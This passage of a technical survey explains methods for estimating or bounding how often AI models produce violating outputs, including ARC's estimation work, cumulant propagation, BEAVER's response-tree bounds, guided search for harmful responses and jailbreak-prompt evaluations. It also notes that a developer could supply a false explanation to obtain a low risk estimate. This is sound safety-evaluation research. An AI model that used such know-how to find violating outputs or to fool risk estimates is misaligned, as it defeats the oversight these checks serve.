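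It uses a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short seed into a long string of bits. The assumption about hard problems makes it possible to build a generator whose strings no circuit of a given size can distinguish from random ones by more than a tiny margin. The circuit under test has that size, so its average output over the generator's strings must be close to its average over all inputs. Otherwise it would distinguish the two. The seeds are so short that a program can try every one and take the average. This involves no random sampling, so under the assumption the result is a deterministic bound with a known margin.

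Many complexity theorists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it. The method would also be impractical for large networks, because the number of seeds is a fixed power of the circuit's size. Even if that power were two, a network that performs a billion operations would need 10^18 runs. Bounding the probability of rare violations would be no easier than with sampling, because a bound of one in a million requires a margin of one in a million or less, and a smaller margin requires more seeds.

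### The matching sampling principle

ARC, the group behind activation extrapolation, uses a deterministic calculation but does not prove a bound. ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims to use a network's structure to estimate how often its output would count as catastrophic, at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation.

Using a network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network indicates that they are independent. Then p is about 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 outputs to find one case, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take a few million in total.

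In the same example, if the analysis overlooked a connection and the three conditions always occur together, p is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Without assuming independence, the three probabilities guarantee only that p is at most one in a million.

ARC's conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, states that every network architecture has an estimator with certain properties. The estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation of the network's structure and a tolerance ε. For any weights, there must be an explanation, no longer than a constant times the length of the weights, with which the estimator meets three requirements at every ε:

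- Its running time is at most a constant times that of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the average squared error of 1/ε² samples.
- It is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces the result from the network's structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose an estimator runs a network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 each time, while the explanation gives no reason to expect anything but 0. A sampler would estimate the average output as about 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2^n, because it has no structural reason to treat the other inputs like those 100.

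As stated, the principle has a loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context. The explanation must be fixed before the context is drawn, and the estimator must be accurate on average over random contexts. There are too many contexts for a short explanation to list the answer for each one.

Because an explanation is useful only if someone can find it, a further version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training. This would roughly double the total computation.

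### Why structure might be enough

ARC's main argument is that any reliable difference between a simple estimate and the truth must have a cause. Suppose a rough calculation gives 50 percent as the share of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1, but the true share is 49 percent. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be a coincidence, something in the circuit produces it, and an explanation can identify what.

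One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share an input. For "(x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3)", treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/16, but the true share is 1/8 because x2 appears in both. Another possible cause is that the output depends on only ten of the inputs and happens to be 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to list the ten inputs, and the estimator can check the combinations one by one.

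In the second case the estimator gains little if it has time for only 512 combinations. This is why the principle is limited to matching sampling. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

ARC reports mechanistic algorithms that match sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. The most developed case so far is a neural network with random weights.

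### Cumulant propagation step by step

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average output of one particular network over random inputs, given its weights. Every layer has n neurons. The weights are independent normal values with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal values.

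The method, *cumulant propagation*, describes the activations in each layer by a few summary numbers, called cumulants, and calculates how each layer changes them. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations' distribution departs from normal.

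The version that stops at the second order works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. If W is the weight matrix, μ the list of averages and Σ the table of variances and covariances, the new values are Wμ and WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply the ReLU. Treat each incoming value Y as normal, and calculate the average of max(0, Y) and its variance from the standard formulas.
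4. For each pair of neurons, multiply the old covariance by the probability that the first neuron's incoming value is positive and by the same probability for the second. This is the first term of an infinite series for the new covariance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, apply step 2 to the last set of weights, and report the averages.

Wu and colleagues get a probability by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this function's input exceeds the threshold.

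This can fail even on a very small network. Let x be a standard normal input, let the two hidden neurons be max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and let a violation occur if their sum is above 3. The sum is the absolute value of x, so p is 0.0027. Cumulant propagation starts with a covariance of −1 between x and −x. After the ReLU, it gives each neuron an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and sets their covariance to −1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The sum then has an average of 0.80 and a variance of 0.18. A normal variable with these values has about a one in eight million chance of exceeding 3, so the estimate is more than 20,000 times too low.

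Part of the error comes from using the wrong covariance. The true value is −0.16. With the correct covariance, the estimate would be 0.00013, still 20 times too low, because the absolute value of x is not normally distributed. Nothing in the calculation indicates that either step went wrong.

Both problems become small in a wide random network. Each incoming value is a sum of many weakly related terms, so it is close to normal by the central limit theorem. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n. The omitted terms of the series contain higher powers of this covariance, so they are tiny.

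The algorithm can also track cumulants up to a higher order K. The average squared error then falls in proportion to 1/n^K, but the algorithm needs more computation. The table gives the approximate amount for a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, expressed as the number of network runs that would take the same number of arithmetic operations. The figures come from the leading terms of the operation counts that Wu and colleagues publish for the version of their algorithm that needs the least computation.

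| Highest order K | Cost in runs of the network | Squared error falls as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/n |
| 2 | 700 | 1/n² |
| 3 | 16,000 | 1/n³ |
| 4 | 3 million | 1/n⁴ |

The method depends on treating a neuron's relation to itself differently from its relation to other neurons. A variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so cutting off its series would leave a constant error. The algorithm instead calculates variances directly, as in step 3, and similarly handles higher-order cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. For odd K, it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. When Wu and colleagues removed these two adjustments, the error no longer fell with width, and the method did worse than sampling.

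### Results for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their algorithm reaches a given average squared error about n times faster than sampling, if the network is wide enough and the required error is small. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so it excludes the ReLU, and treats the depth as fixed. The average is over random weights, so the theorem does not bound the error for any individual network.

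The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. The true averages came from about 17 billion samples per network. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. For eight, they were less efficient than sampling once K reached 4. The method's error appears to grow in proportion to depth to the power K, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow, deep networks, a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse.

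These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage was generally smaller in running time, although the algorithm still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to inefficient code for a small share of the operations. Their counts also leave out repeated calculations that a better program could avoid, so they apply to an implementation that has not yet been written.

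The results for rare events are the most relevant to violation probabilities. In networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers and a final threshold of 3, Wu and colleagues compared third-order cumulant propagation with plain sampling using 5,695 samples, which takes about as many operations. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability is below about 0.0002. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error of under 30 percent for probabilities near two in a million. It remained the best of the methods tested down to about two in 100 million, below which no method tested was much better than guessing zero.

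The other methods included fitting a normal distribution to sampled scores but not importance sampling, which had the lowest error in ARC's earlier experiments on small language models. It is therefore unclear whether cumulant propagation is the best method even for these networks.

### Small trained networks

Training makes the problem harder. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the 2026 results, explains that the method starts from a normal distribution and tracks only the lowest-order departures from it, while in a trained network particular higher-order departures can matter much more. There are far too many of these to track them all, so the algorithm would need advice about which to include. ARC hopes to update this advice with every training step, but has not yet shown how.

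ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights for testing such ideas. The networks ARC has studied most are trained to read a list of random numbers one at a time and give the position of the second largest. The quantity to estimate is the network's accuracy, which is one minus the probability of a wrong answer.

The smallest of these networks has ten weights and takes two numbers as input. It chooses between the two positions by comparing two scores, and the difference between the scores is linear on each of six wedges of the plane. The network is always right in four of the wedges. In the other two, the boundary between its answers is tilted very slightly away from the line where the numbers are equal. The size of the tilt gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well. Because the analysis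 covers every wedge, calculating the tilt more precisely would give p exactly, so the guarantee can be kept for this network.

The number of such regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, which rules out the same approach for larger cases. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions for a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. This method was roughly as efficient as sampling.

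The next network has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number seen before the latest one. ARC used this understanding to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99 percent accurate, but could not use it to estimate the original network's accuracy. Most of the remaining neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in the description of each neuron add up.

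Sampling ten thousand random lists estimates this network's accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This takes about 30 million multiplications, or less than a second on a laptop. ARC has published the network as an open challenge and says that matching sampling on most of its larger models would be "a major research breakthrough".

### What the estimates could be used for, and the objections

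ARC continues this work because it wants to use such estimates in training. Ordinary training adjusts a network based on its performance on sampled inputs, so a disastrous but very rare failure may never occur in the sample and never affect the weights. An estimate calculated from the weights could include this failure, and training could then reduce its probability even if no one had seen it happen. ARC also considers random networks a natural starting point because every network begins training with random weights.

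Wu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a small scale by teaching a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. It worked slightly less well than ordinary training. One possible reason is that errors from sampling vary from step to step and partly cancel, while the estimate's errors are systematic. Systematic errors could be a serious problem for safety, since training that lowers an estimate of p may do so by moving the network to a region where the estimate is too low.

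The explanation is a further weakness for anyone who has to judge a reported estimate, because ARC does not require the estimator to check whether it is true. ARC argues that this is acceptable when the explanation comes from a process that observed the training, because the estimate is then accurate on average over the randomness of training. But an outside auditor would have to trust that process, and a developer could supply a false explanation that leads to a low estimate. ARC also considers an estimator that can verify the explanation, but this would multiply the running time by the number of weights, and ARC does not expect that to be practical.

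The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs and the detector. A normal distribution has one, but the prompts people send to a chatbot are available only as examples. Wu and colleagues list such distributions among the main open problems. ARC suggests placing a generative model, which turns random numbers into realistic inputs, in front of the network and analysing the two together. The estimator would also have to analyse the detector, so this approach would not work with human judges. If the detector is itself a language model, it could be as hard to analyse as the chatbot.

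## Deterministic bounds on a language model's responses

For a fixed prompt, an analyst who can see the model's token probabilities can bound p without analysing the weights, by adding up the exact probabilities of the responses she has checked. A larger network only makes each run slower, so the method works on models with tens of billions of weights, but the number of possible responses limits it.

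### The tree of responses

The possible responses form a tree. Its root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. Running the network once on the prompt and a partial response gives the probability of each possible next token, so one run *expands* that partial response into all its one-token extensions. The probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities on the path from the root.

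At any moment, the end points of the explored tree are of three kinds:

- violating: finished responses that violate the property and, if the property is prefix-closed, partial responses that already violate it;
- acceptable: finished responses that meet the property;
- undecided: all other partial responses.

The bounds are the same sums as for boxes of inputs:

total probability of violating end points ≤ p ≤ 1 − total probability of acceptable end points.

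Take a toy model with three tokens: A, B and a marker that ends the response. A violation is any response in which B directly follows A. The next token depends only on the last one:

| Last token | A | B | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The analyst always expands the most probable undecided response.

| Run | Expands | Newly acceptable | Newly violating | Bounds on p | Undecided mass |
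|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty response | empty, 0.20 | none | 0 to 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | B, 0.30 | none | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | A, 0.21 | AB, 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 4 | BA | BA, 0.07 | BAB, 0.02 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 5 | BB | BB, 0.06 | none | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.08 |

This model is simple enough that p can be calculated exactly, and it is 0.094. In the third run, AB and all its continuations count toward the lower bound, because no later token can undo the violation. If the detector could classify only finished responses, AB would stay undecided and the lower bound would still be zero.

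### Choosing what to expand

Suresh and colleagues automated this method in a program called BEAVER, which also expands the most probable undecided response first. They prove that no other order needs fewer runs to reduce the probability of every undecided response to at most ε. This order takes one run for each partial response with a probability above ε.

The theorem limits the probability of the largest undecided response, but not the total probability of all of them. In a worked example, Suresh and colleagues stop at an ε of 0.08 with an undecided mass of 0.33 spread over many small branches. The rule also doesn't always give the tightest bounds for a given number of runs. Suppose one undecided response has probability 0.5 but never ends at the next token, while another has probability 0.3 and ends there 90 percent of the time. Expanding the first may settle nothing, while expanding the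 second settles at least 0.27. The program can't choose between them on this basis because it doesn't have the probabilities of ending until it expands the responses.

The bounds are sound whatever order the responses are explored in. Suresh and colleagues tried two alternative orders. One picks undecided responses at random in proportion to their probability, and the other favours parts of the tree where it has already found violations. Both needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many runs to meet the same stopping rule. For one model's answers to coding prompts, the extra runs let the alternatives prove that p was below 0.1 for 65 and 73 prompts out of 300, compared with 54.

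### Pruned probability

Current vocabularies contain around 150,000 tokens, far too many to store at every expansion. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 likeliest next tokens, drops those outside the top 99 percent of the probability, and holds at most 10,000 undecided responses at a time. It adds the probability of everything it discards, the *pruned mass*, to the upper bound:

upper bound on p = violating + undecided + pruned.

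The filters can therefore loosen the bounds but never invalidate them. Top-k and top-p decoding, by contrast, change the distribution itself.

BEAVER never recovers pruned mass, so the gap between its bounds is always at least as large as the mass it has pruned. The 99 percent filter alone can discard up to 1 percent of the remaining mass at each step, or up to 1 − 0.99^32 (about 27 percent) over 32 tokens. In the latest experiments, the pruned mass averaged much less, 0.15 percent for prompts about email addresses and 2.4 percent for coding prompts. With these filters, BEAVER still could not prove p to be below 2 percent for a typical coding prompt, however long it ran.

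### Results, and how they changed between versions

The first experiments covered 12 open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The limit on response length ranged from 16 to 48 tokens, and BEAVER could run the network 100 times per prompt. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER could prove that p was above 0.1. For Phi-4, 57 percent of the prompts that might make it leak an email address were risky, as were 14 percent of the coding prompts. None of the prompts meant to elicit stereotypes or toxic language were risky for Phi-4.

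Such zeros may not be signs of safety, although Suresh and colleagues read them that way. BEAVER used an average of 99 of its 100 runs on Phi-4's stereotype and toxicity prompts, so it almost always ran out of budget before the bounds closed. Suresh and colleagues raise the same concern about another model, Llama-3.2-3B.

The latest version of the paper replaces these experiments. It has five models, the largest with 70 billion weights, and three tasks with 300 prompts each, and allows up to 500 or 2,500 runs per prompt. It also reports separately the prompts for which BEAVER proves p to be below 0.1 ("safe") and those it cannot settle ("open"). The meaning of the tolerance changed too. It used to be the total undecided mass, and is now the probability of the largest undecided response. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

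| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Open | Average runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 153 | 147 | 0 | 16 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 103 | 54 | 143 | 1,131 |
| Toxic language | 32 tokens | 54 | 142 | 104 | 560 |

Email addresses are short and the model usually has only a few candidates, so a handful of responses have nearly all the probability. For code, almost half the prompts remain undecided after more than 1,000 runs.

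The results depend heavily on the decoding settings. The figures above are for temperature 1 without truncation. With a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, the number of open prompts fell to 9 for code and 21 for toxicity, with about 305 runs per prompt. Greedy decoding left none open. An operator who deploys fixed settings should therefore bound p for those settings, which is more relevant and takes less work.

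Repeating the same BEAVER test also changed the verdict for three to six of the 300 prompts, because the software that serves the model returned slightly different token probabilities each time. The same rounding problem affects bounds computed from the weights. A deterministic bound holds only for the probabilities used to compute it.

### Testing the comparison with sampling

In the earlier version, Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling baseline on six of the models. BEAVER flagged 25.0 percent of the coding prompts as risky, while the baseline flagged 8.8 percent with ten times the budget. For toxicity, the figures were 10.3 and 4.0 percent, and for email addresses the two methods' results were almost equal. They concluded that ad-hoc sampling is "the wrong primitive for risk assessment".

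The baseline draws responses at random, ignores repeats, and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it has seen, rather than computing a confidence bound. Suppose it draws 31 different responses, each with a probability of 0.001, and all 31 violate the property. Its lower bound on p is only 0.031, and it does not flag the prompt. A Clopper-Pearson interval from the same 31 responses puts p above 0.88 with 95% confidence.

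Each generated token takes one run of the network, so a budget of 1,000 runs is enough for 31 responses of 32 tokens. If at least eight of the 31 violate the property, the 95% confidence interval for the violation probability lies entirely above 0.1. (With a one-sided bound, seven are enough.) The eight-violation test would flag a prompt with a violation probability of 0.4 about 97 percent of the time and one with a violation probability of 0.2 about 27 percent of the time. It requires only text access to the model.

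In the latest version the difference on coding prompts has nearly disappeared. For Qwen3-30B, BEAVER flags 97 of 300 prompts and the baseline 95, although the baseline uses about 530,000 runs in total and BEAVER about 320,000. The difference on toxicity is larger than before, at 93 prompts against 4. (The abstract's figure of up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts presumably pools the models.)

The toxicity result mostly reflects the baseline's weakness. On a subset of 50 toxicity prompts, BEAVER flagged 47 for Gemma-3-12B and the baseline flagged 8. BEAVER's bounds put the average p on these prompts between 0.70 and 0.96. A budget of 2,500 runs is enough to sample 78 responses, and the Clopper-Pearson interval lies above 0.1 if at least 14 of them are violations. A prompt with p = 0.3 reaches that number about 99 percent of the time, so this standard method would probably have flagged nearly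 all the same prompts.

Sampling can also show that a prompt is low-risk. If none of the 78 responses violates the property, the upper end of the same interval is below 0.05, whereas BEAVER leaves many low-risk prompts undecided. But BEAVER's verdicts have no error rate, so they need no correction when the analyst tests hundreds of prompts.

### Searching for rare violations

Expanding the most probable response first is a poor way to find a violation that the model hardly ever commits. Nazeri and colleagues search the same tree with a guide. Like Angell and colleagues, they compare average activations to find a direction, here one associated with harmful responses. They use 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses that an unrestricted model gave to the prompt. The program then works as follows:

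1. Score each undecided response by how closely its activations point in the harmful direction, multiplied by its probability.
2. Expand the response with the highest score, keeping only its 10 or 20 likeliest next tokens.
3. Run the detector on each extension. If it finds a violation, add the extension's probability to the lower bound and stop exploring that branch.
4. After half the budget is gone, take the highest-scoring undecided responses and extend each with its single likeliest token until it violates the property or reaches the length limit.

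The lower bound is sound even if the direction is meaningless, because the probabilities of any set of non-overlapping violating branches sum to at most p. A bad direction only results in wasted runs. The search requires white-box access to read the activations, but checking the result requires only the token probabilities of the responses found. The printed pseudocode for the last step doesn't remove each response once it is finished, so a literal implementation could count the same response twice.

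Nazeri and colleagues tested four harmful requests on Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B at several temperatures, with 1,000 generated tokens per test. Ordinary sampling produced about 11 to 95 samples per test, none of which contained a violation, so its lower confidence bound was always zero. The guided search proved lower bounds from 3.6 × 10^−34 to 1.3 × 10^−6, except for Phi-4 at the lowest temperature, where its bound was also zero.

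Suresh and colleagues compared their program, BEAVER, with their own implementation of this guided search on 50 coding and 50 toxicity prompts. For both models they tried, the guided search proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did. On toxicity for Gemma-3-12B, for example, it proved 20 prompts risky and BEAVER proved 47. But a prompt counted as risky only if p was above 0.1, where violations are common and can often be found among the most probable responses. The test does not show which program is better at finding violations with a probability of one in a billion.

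### What a tiny lower bound shows

A lower bound of 10^−34 proves that the model can violate the property under the stated settings. This is trivial under plain sampling, because softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model can produce any text within the length limit. It is less trivial under top-k sampling with k = 10, because every token of the violating response must be among the ten most likely at its position.

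The bound has no practical consequence for how often violations happen. If a chatbot gave 100 million responses a day, all to this prompt, a probability of 3.6 × 10^−34 would mean one violation in about 10^23 years. At the other end of the range, a probability of 1.3 × 10^−6 would mean at least 130 violations a day, which an operator would want to know about.

A small lower bound is also no evidence that violations are rare. For Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.4, the lower bound is 3.6 × 10^−34 and the upper confidence bound from sampling is 0.26. The true probability could be anywhere between them. The bounds cannot be used to rank models or settings either, because each depends on what the search found. For one request to Llama, the bound at temperature 0.4 was 74 times the bound at temperature 1.0, but this does not mean the higher temperature is safer.

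The violating responses may be more useful than the bound. For Phi-4, the search found a token that had a low probability but was still among the ten most likely, and the model violated the property after it. Ordinary sampling would almost never have revealed this case, but a developer can train the model against it once it is found.

### Converting the model to a Markov chain

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) build the same kind of tree but check it with existing verification software. They treat the tree as a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A partial response gets its own state if its last token has a probability of at least 0.5 percent given the tokens before it, and the whole partial response has a probability of at least 0.01 percent. The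 remaining probability goes to a "low probability" state. Responses longer than 20 tokens go to a "truncated" state, and responses that break the output format go to a separate state.

A program called PRISM then computes the probability that the chain reaches a finished response with a stated property. The main theorem is

P_chain ≤ P_model ≤ P_chain + diverted probability,

where the diverted probability is the total in the three special states. This is the undecided mass again, except that a response in the wrong format can't become valid later, so its probability can be left out of the upper bound.

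The main test used a small model, with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens, that reads a description of a metal part and lists the operations for making it. Shape-giving operations have to come first, then secondary ones, then finishing. There are only 7,840 possible parts. Spieker and colleagues tested versions of the model trained on 1 to 70 percent of them:

| Share of parts used in training | Exact answers on test parts | Average probability of retained finished plans | Test parts with correct order proven at least 90% likely |
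|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

The accuracy figures are for greedy decoding. Once 15 percent of the parts are in the training set, these figures no longer distinguish the models, but the bounds still do. For the best model, the bounds prove that the probability of sampling a plan in the wrong order is at most 10 percent for every test part. This is a rare example of a useful deterministic upper bound on p across a whole set of inputs. It is possible because the model gives almost all the probability to one token at each step, so the average chain has only 18 states.

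Spieker and colleagues describe the missing 9 percent in the 15 percent model as probability that greedy decoding hides, but this mass is undecided, and they have not shown that it contains errors. From 10 percent training onwards, the retained plans contain no ordering violations, so the rise in the last column comes from shrinking undecided mass. Spieker and colleagues point out that the plans that were not retained could still contain violations.

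There are also two tools for inspecting a chain. The first repeatedly expands the most probable discarded branches. After five rounds, the median undecided mass fell from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30 percent model, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1 percent model. The second finds the most probable violation. It gives each step a length of −ln(probability), so the most probable response is the shortest path, which a standard algorithm can find. For the 1 percent model, the most probable misordered plan it found had a probability of 0.0035.

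A larger vocabulary makes the bounds much wider. In a second test, a model with 87 million weights and about 2,700 tokens wrote descriptions of molecules, and a chemistry program checked whether they were valid. The average chain had 13,150 states and took nearly nine minutes to build and check. Among the 90 prompts with at least one valid result, finished responses had a total probability of 0.248 on average, and valid ones 0.084, so the average violation probability is between about 0.16 and 0.92. Spieker and colleagues report that invalid responses make up roughly 66 percent of the finished probability, but that share applies only to the quarter of the distribution they explored.

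### Why low risk is harder to prove

To prove that p is above 0.1, an analyst has to find violating responses with a total probability of 0.1. A few may be enough if they are very likely, and for a prefix-closed property one violating beginning covers all its continuations. But to prove that p is below 0.1, she has to find acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.9, and she can't count a response as acceptable until it ends, because the next token could always start a violation.

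The number of responses she needs depends on how predictable the text is. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If each token adds h bits on average, a response of n tokens is one of roughly 2^(hn) typical responses, each with a probability of around 2^(−hn). At half a bit per token, which is fairly predictable text, the numbers are:

| Length of response | Typical responses |
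|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 256 |
| 32 tokens | 65,536 |
| 128 tokens | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 500 tokens | 1.8 × 10^75 |

The last number is 2^250. No computer could list even a tiny fraction of that many responses, though 500 tokens is only a page of text.

BEAVER's results show this growth at 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, reducing the tolerance by a factor of ten took five to seven times as many runs. Two such reductions lowered the average undecided mass from 0.39 to 0.25 and then 0.15 for code, and from 0.27 to 0.22 and then 0.18 for toxicity. If the trend for code continued, reaching an undecided mass of 0.01 would take about 80 million runs per prompt and would also require looser filters. Sampling would take about 2.4 million runs to give an interval that narrow, based on the 74,000 samples required by Hoeffding's inequality.

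A refusal is usually safe, but this can be hard to prove because a model can decline a request in many wordings. Suresh and colleagues found 301 cases in which one model's written reasoning concluded that it should refuse a toxic request. BEAVER could prove a low violation probability for the answer in only one of them.

Some properties, such as whether a response starts with "yes", depend on just the first few tokens, so the analyst has to explore only that part of the tree of possible responses. For other properties, an operator can change the system to make a guarantee possible.

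### Upper bounds by altering the system

The simplest change is to block specific outputs. If the sampling program never lets the model complete a particular bank account number, the probability that the model outputs that exact number is zero for every prompt. This works only for strings the operator can list.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don’t Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, present a more flexible method called VALID, which is meant to keep a chatbot on its subject. It adds a second, smaller language model, the *guide*, trained only on text about that subject. The guide computes the probability G(y) of a response y without seeing the user's prompt. The main model computes L(y | x), the probability of the same response given the prompt x. The altered system then works as follows:

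1. Draw a response y of N tokens from the main model.
2. Return it if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a constant that the operator chooses.
3. Otherwise draw again, up to T times in all, and then decline to answer.

For every response y and every prompt x, the altered system satisfies

P(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The bound holds because, in any one attempt, the system returns y with probability at most L(y | x), and only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The probability of returning y is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y) in one attempt and at most T times that over T attempts. The bound does not depend on the prompt, so it also applies to attackers, including those who use undiscovered jailbreaks.

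Suppose k is 3 and T is 1, so the system accepts a response only if the main model gives each token at most eight times the guide's probability on average. An off-topic response has 20 tokens, and the guide gives each a probability of 0.01. The bound is then (8 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−22. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model give each token a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 50 and the system rejects the response. A prompt can get the response accepted only if the main model gives each token a probability of at most 0.08 on average, and then the model hardly ever produces it.

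This bounds the probability of one response, whereas p is the sum over all forbidden responses. Emde and colleagues call that sum intractable because there are exponentially many such responses, so they compute the largest bound over a finite set of off-topic examples instead. They suggest a bound of about 10^−9 for an operator who receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year from such a set. That is right if the set contains one response, but with 1,000 responses, each with a probability of 10^−9, the system could produce about 300 a year.

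Adding up the bounds does give a formula for p. If no response has more than N tokens and k is positive, then for every prompt

p ≤ T × 2^(kN) × (probability that the guide itself produces a forbidden response).

An analyst could bound the last factor by sampling from the guide. But with k = 3 and N = 20 tokens, 2^(kN) is about 10^18, and sampling can't show that the guide's failure rate is below 10^−18. The formula is useful only if responses are very short or k is close to zero, and a small k makes the system reject more legitimate answers.

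Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical chatbot, the main model had 8 billion weights and the guide 184 million. When computing the bounds for individual responses, they chose k so that the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic responses, which is enough for users to notice. The guarantee covers only the subject of a response, so a medical answer that gives a dangerously wrong dose still counts as on topic.

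### Deterministic bounds for sampled prompts

*Lumos* covers a population of prompts by averaging deterministic bounds over a random sample. Suresh and colleagues instead count the sampled prompts that BEAVER proves risky. In the earlier version of their paper, they drew 50 random jailbreak texts and placed each before the same request for an email address. For Llama-3.2-3B, BEAVER proved 29 of the 50 prompts risky, meaning that the violation probability was above 0.1. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts is 0.432 to 0.718. For Qwen3-4B, it proved 21 risky, with an interval of 0.282 to 0.568.

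For Llama, the lower end of the interval shows with 95% confidence that at least 43 percent of the jailbreak texts in this distribution make the model leak an address more than a tenth of the time, so p over the whole distribution is at least 0.043. The upper end bounds only the share of prompts that BEAVER would flag with this budget, and some of the prompts it left undecided may also be risky. Suresh and colleagues state this limitation in the latest version of their paper.

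That version draws 300 prompts for each task. For toxicity, the interval for the share of risky prompts runs from 0.138 to 0.228 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.903 to 0.961 for Gemma-3-12B. The intervals apply only to a population of 5,000 prompts, made by combining each of 50 requests with 100 jailbreak texts.

Unlike a single sampled response per prompt, per-prompt bounds can distinguish a model that occasionally fails on every prompt from one that always fails on a few. The bounds also hold with certainty, so the only statistical error comes from sampling the prompts.

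Deterministic bounds add little when estimating the average over a population of prompts. On the email task, BEAVER put Qwen3-4B's average violation probability over the 300 sampled prompts between 0.483 and 0.487. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.078 for the random choice of prompts, so p for the population is between about 0.40 and 0.57. If the analyst had drawn one response to each prompt and seen 145 violations, the Clopper-Pearson interval would be narrower, from 0.43 to 0.54.

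Models that write out their reasoning before answering add another source of randomness. The reasoning can be far too long for a tree, so Suresh and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the violation probability of the short answer that followed. For one model with 14 billion weights, seven of the ten toxicity prompts and nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others. A deterministic bound on the answer after one piece of reasoning therefore doesn't bound the prompt's overall violation probability.

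Checking the code in a model's reasoning did not reliably show whether its final answer was risky. In 164 cases, the code that a model with 30 billion weights drafted while reasoning passed the security check, but BEAVER proved that the final answer was risky in 80 of those cases. In the cases Suresh and colleagues inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the line that would contain the flaw.

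## Bounding a large closed-source model

An outside evaluator who pays for a commercial interface can send prompts and read responses, which is enough to compute a confidence bound, and other kinds of access allow other bounds.

| Access | Deterministic bounds | Statistical results |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | only that p is above zero, once a violation appears | confidence bounds, for one prompt or a population |
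| Some token probabilities | tree bounds for one prompt, with all unlisted tokens undecided | the same |
| All token probabilities | tree bounds for one prompt, as tight as computing time allows | also lower bounds from importance sampling |
| Weights | also bounds over a range of inputs, but only for small networks | also proposals made by altering the model |

The two middle rows assume that the evaluator can choose the beginning of a response and ask for the probabilities of the next token.

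### What the vendors return

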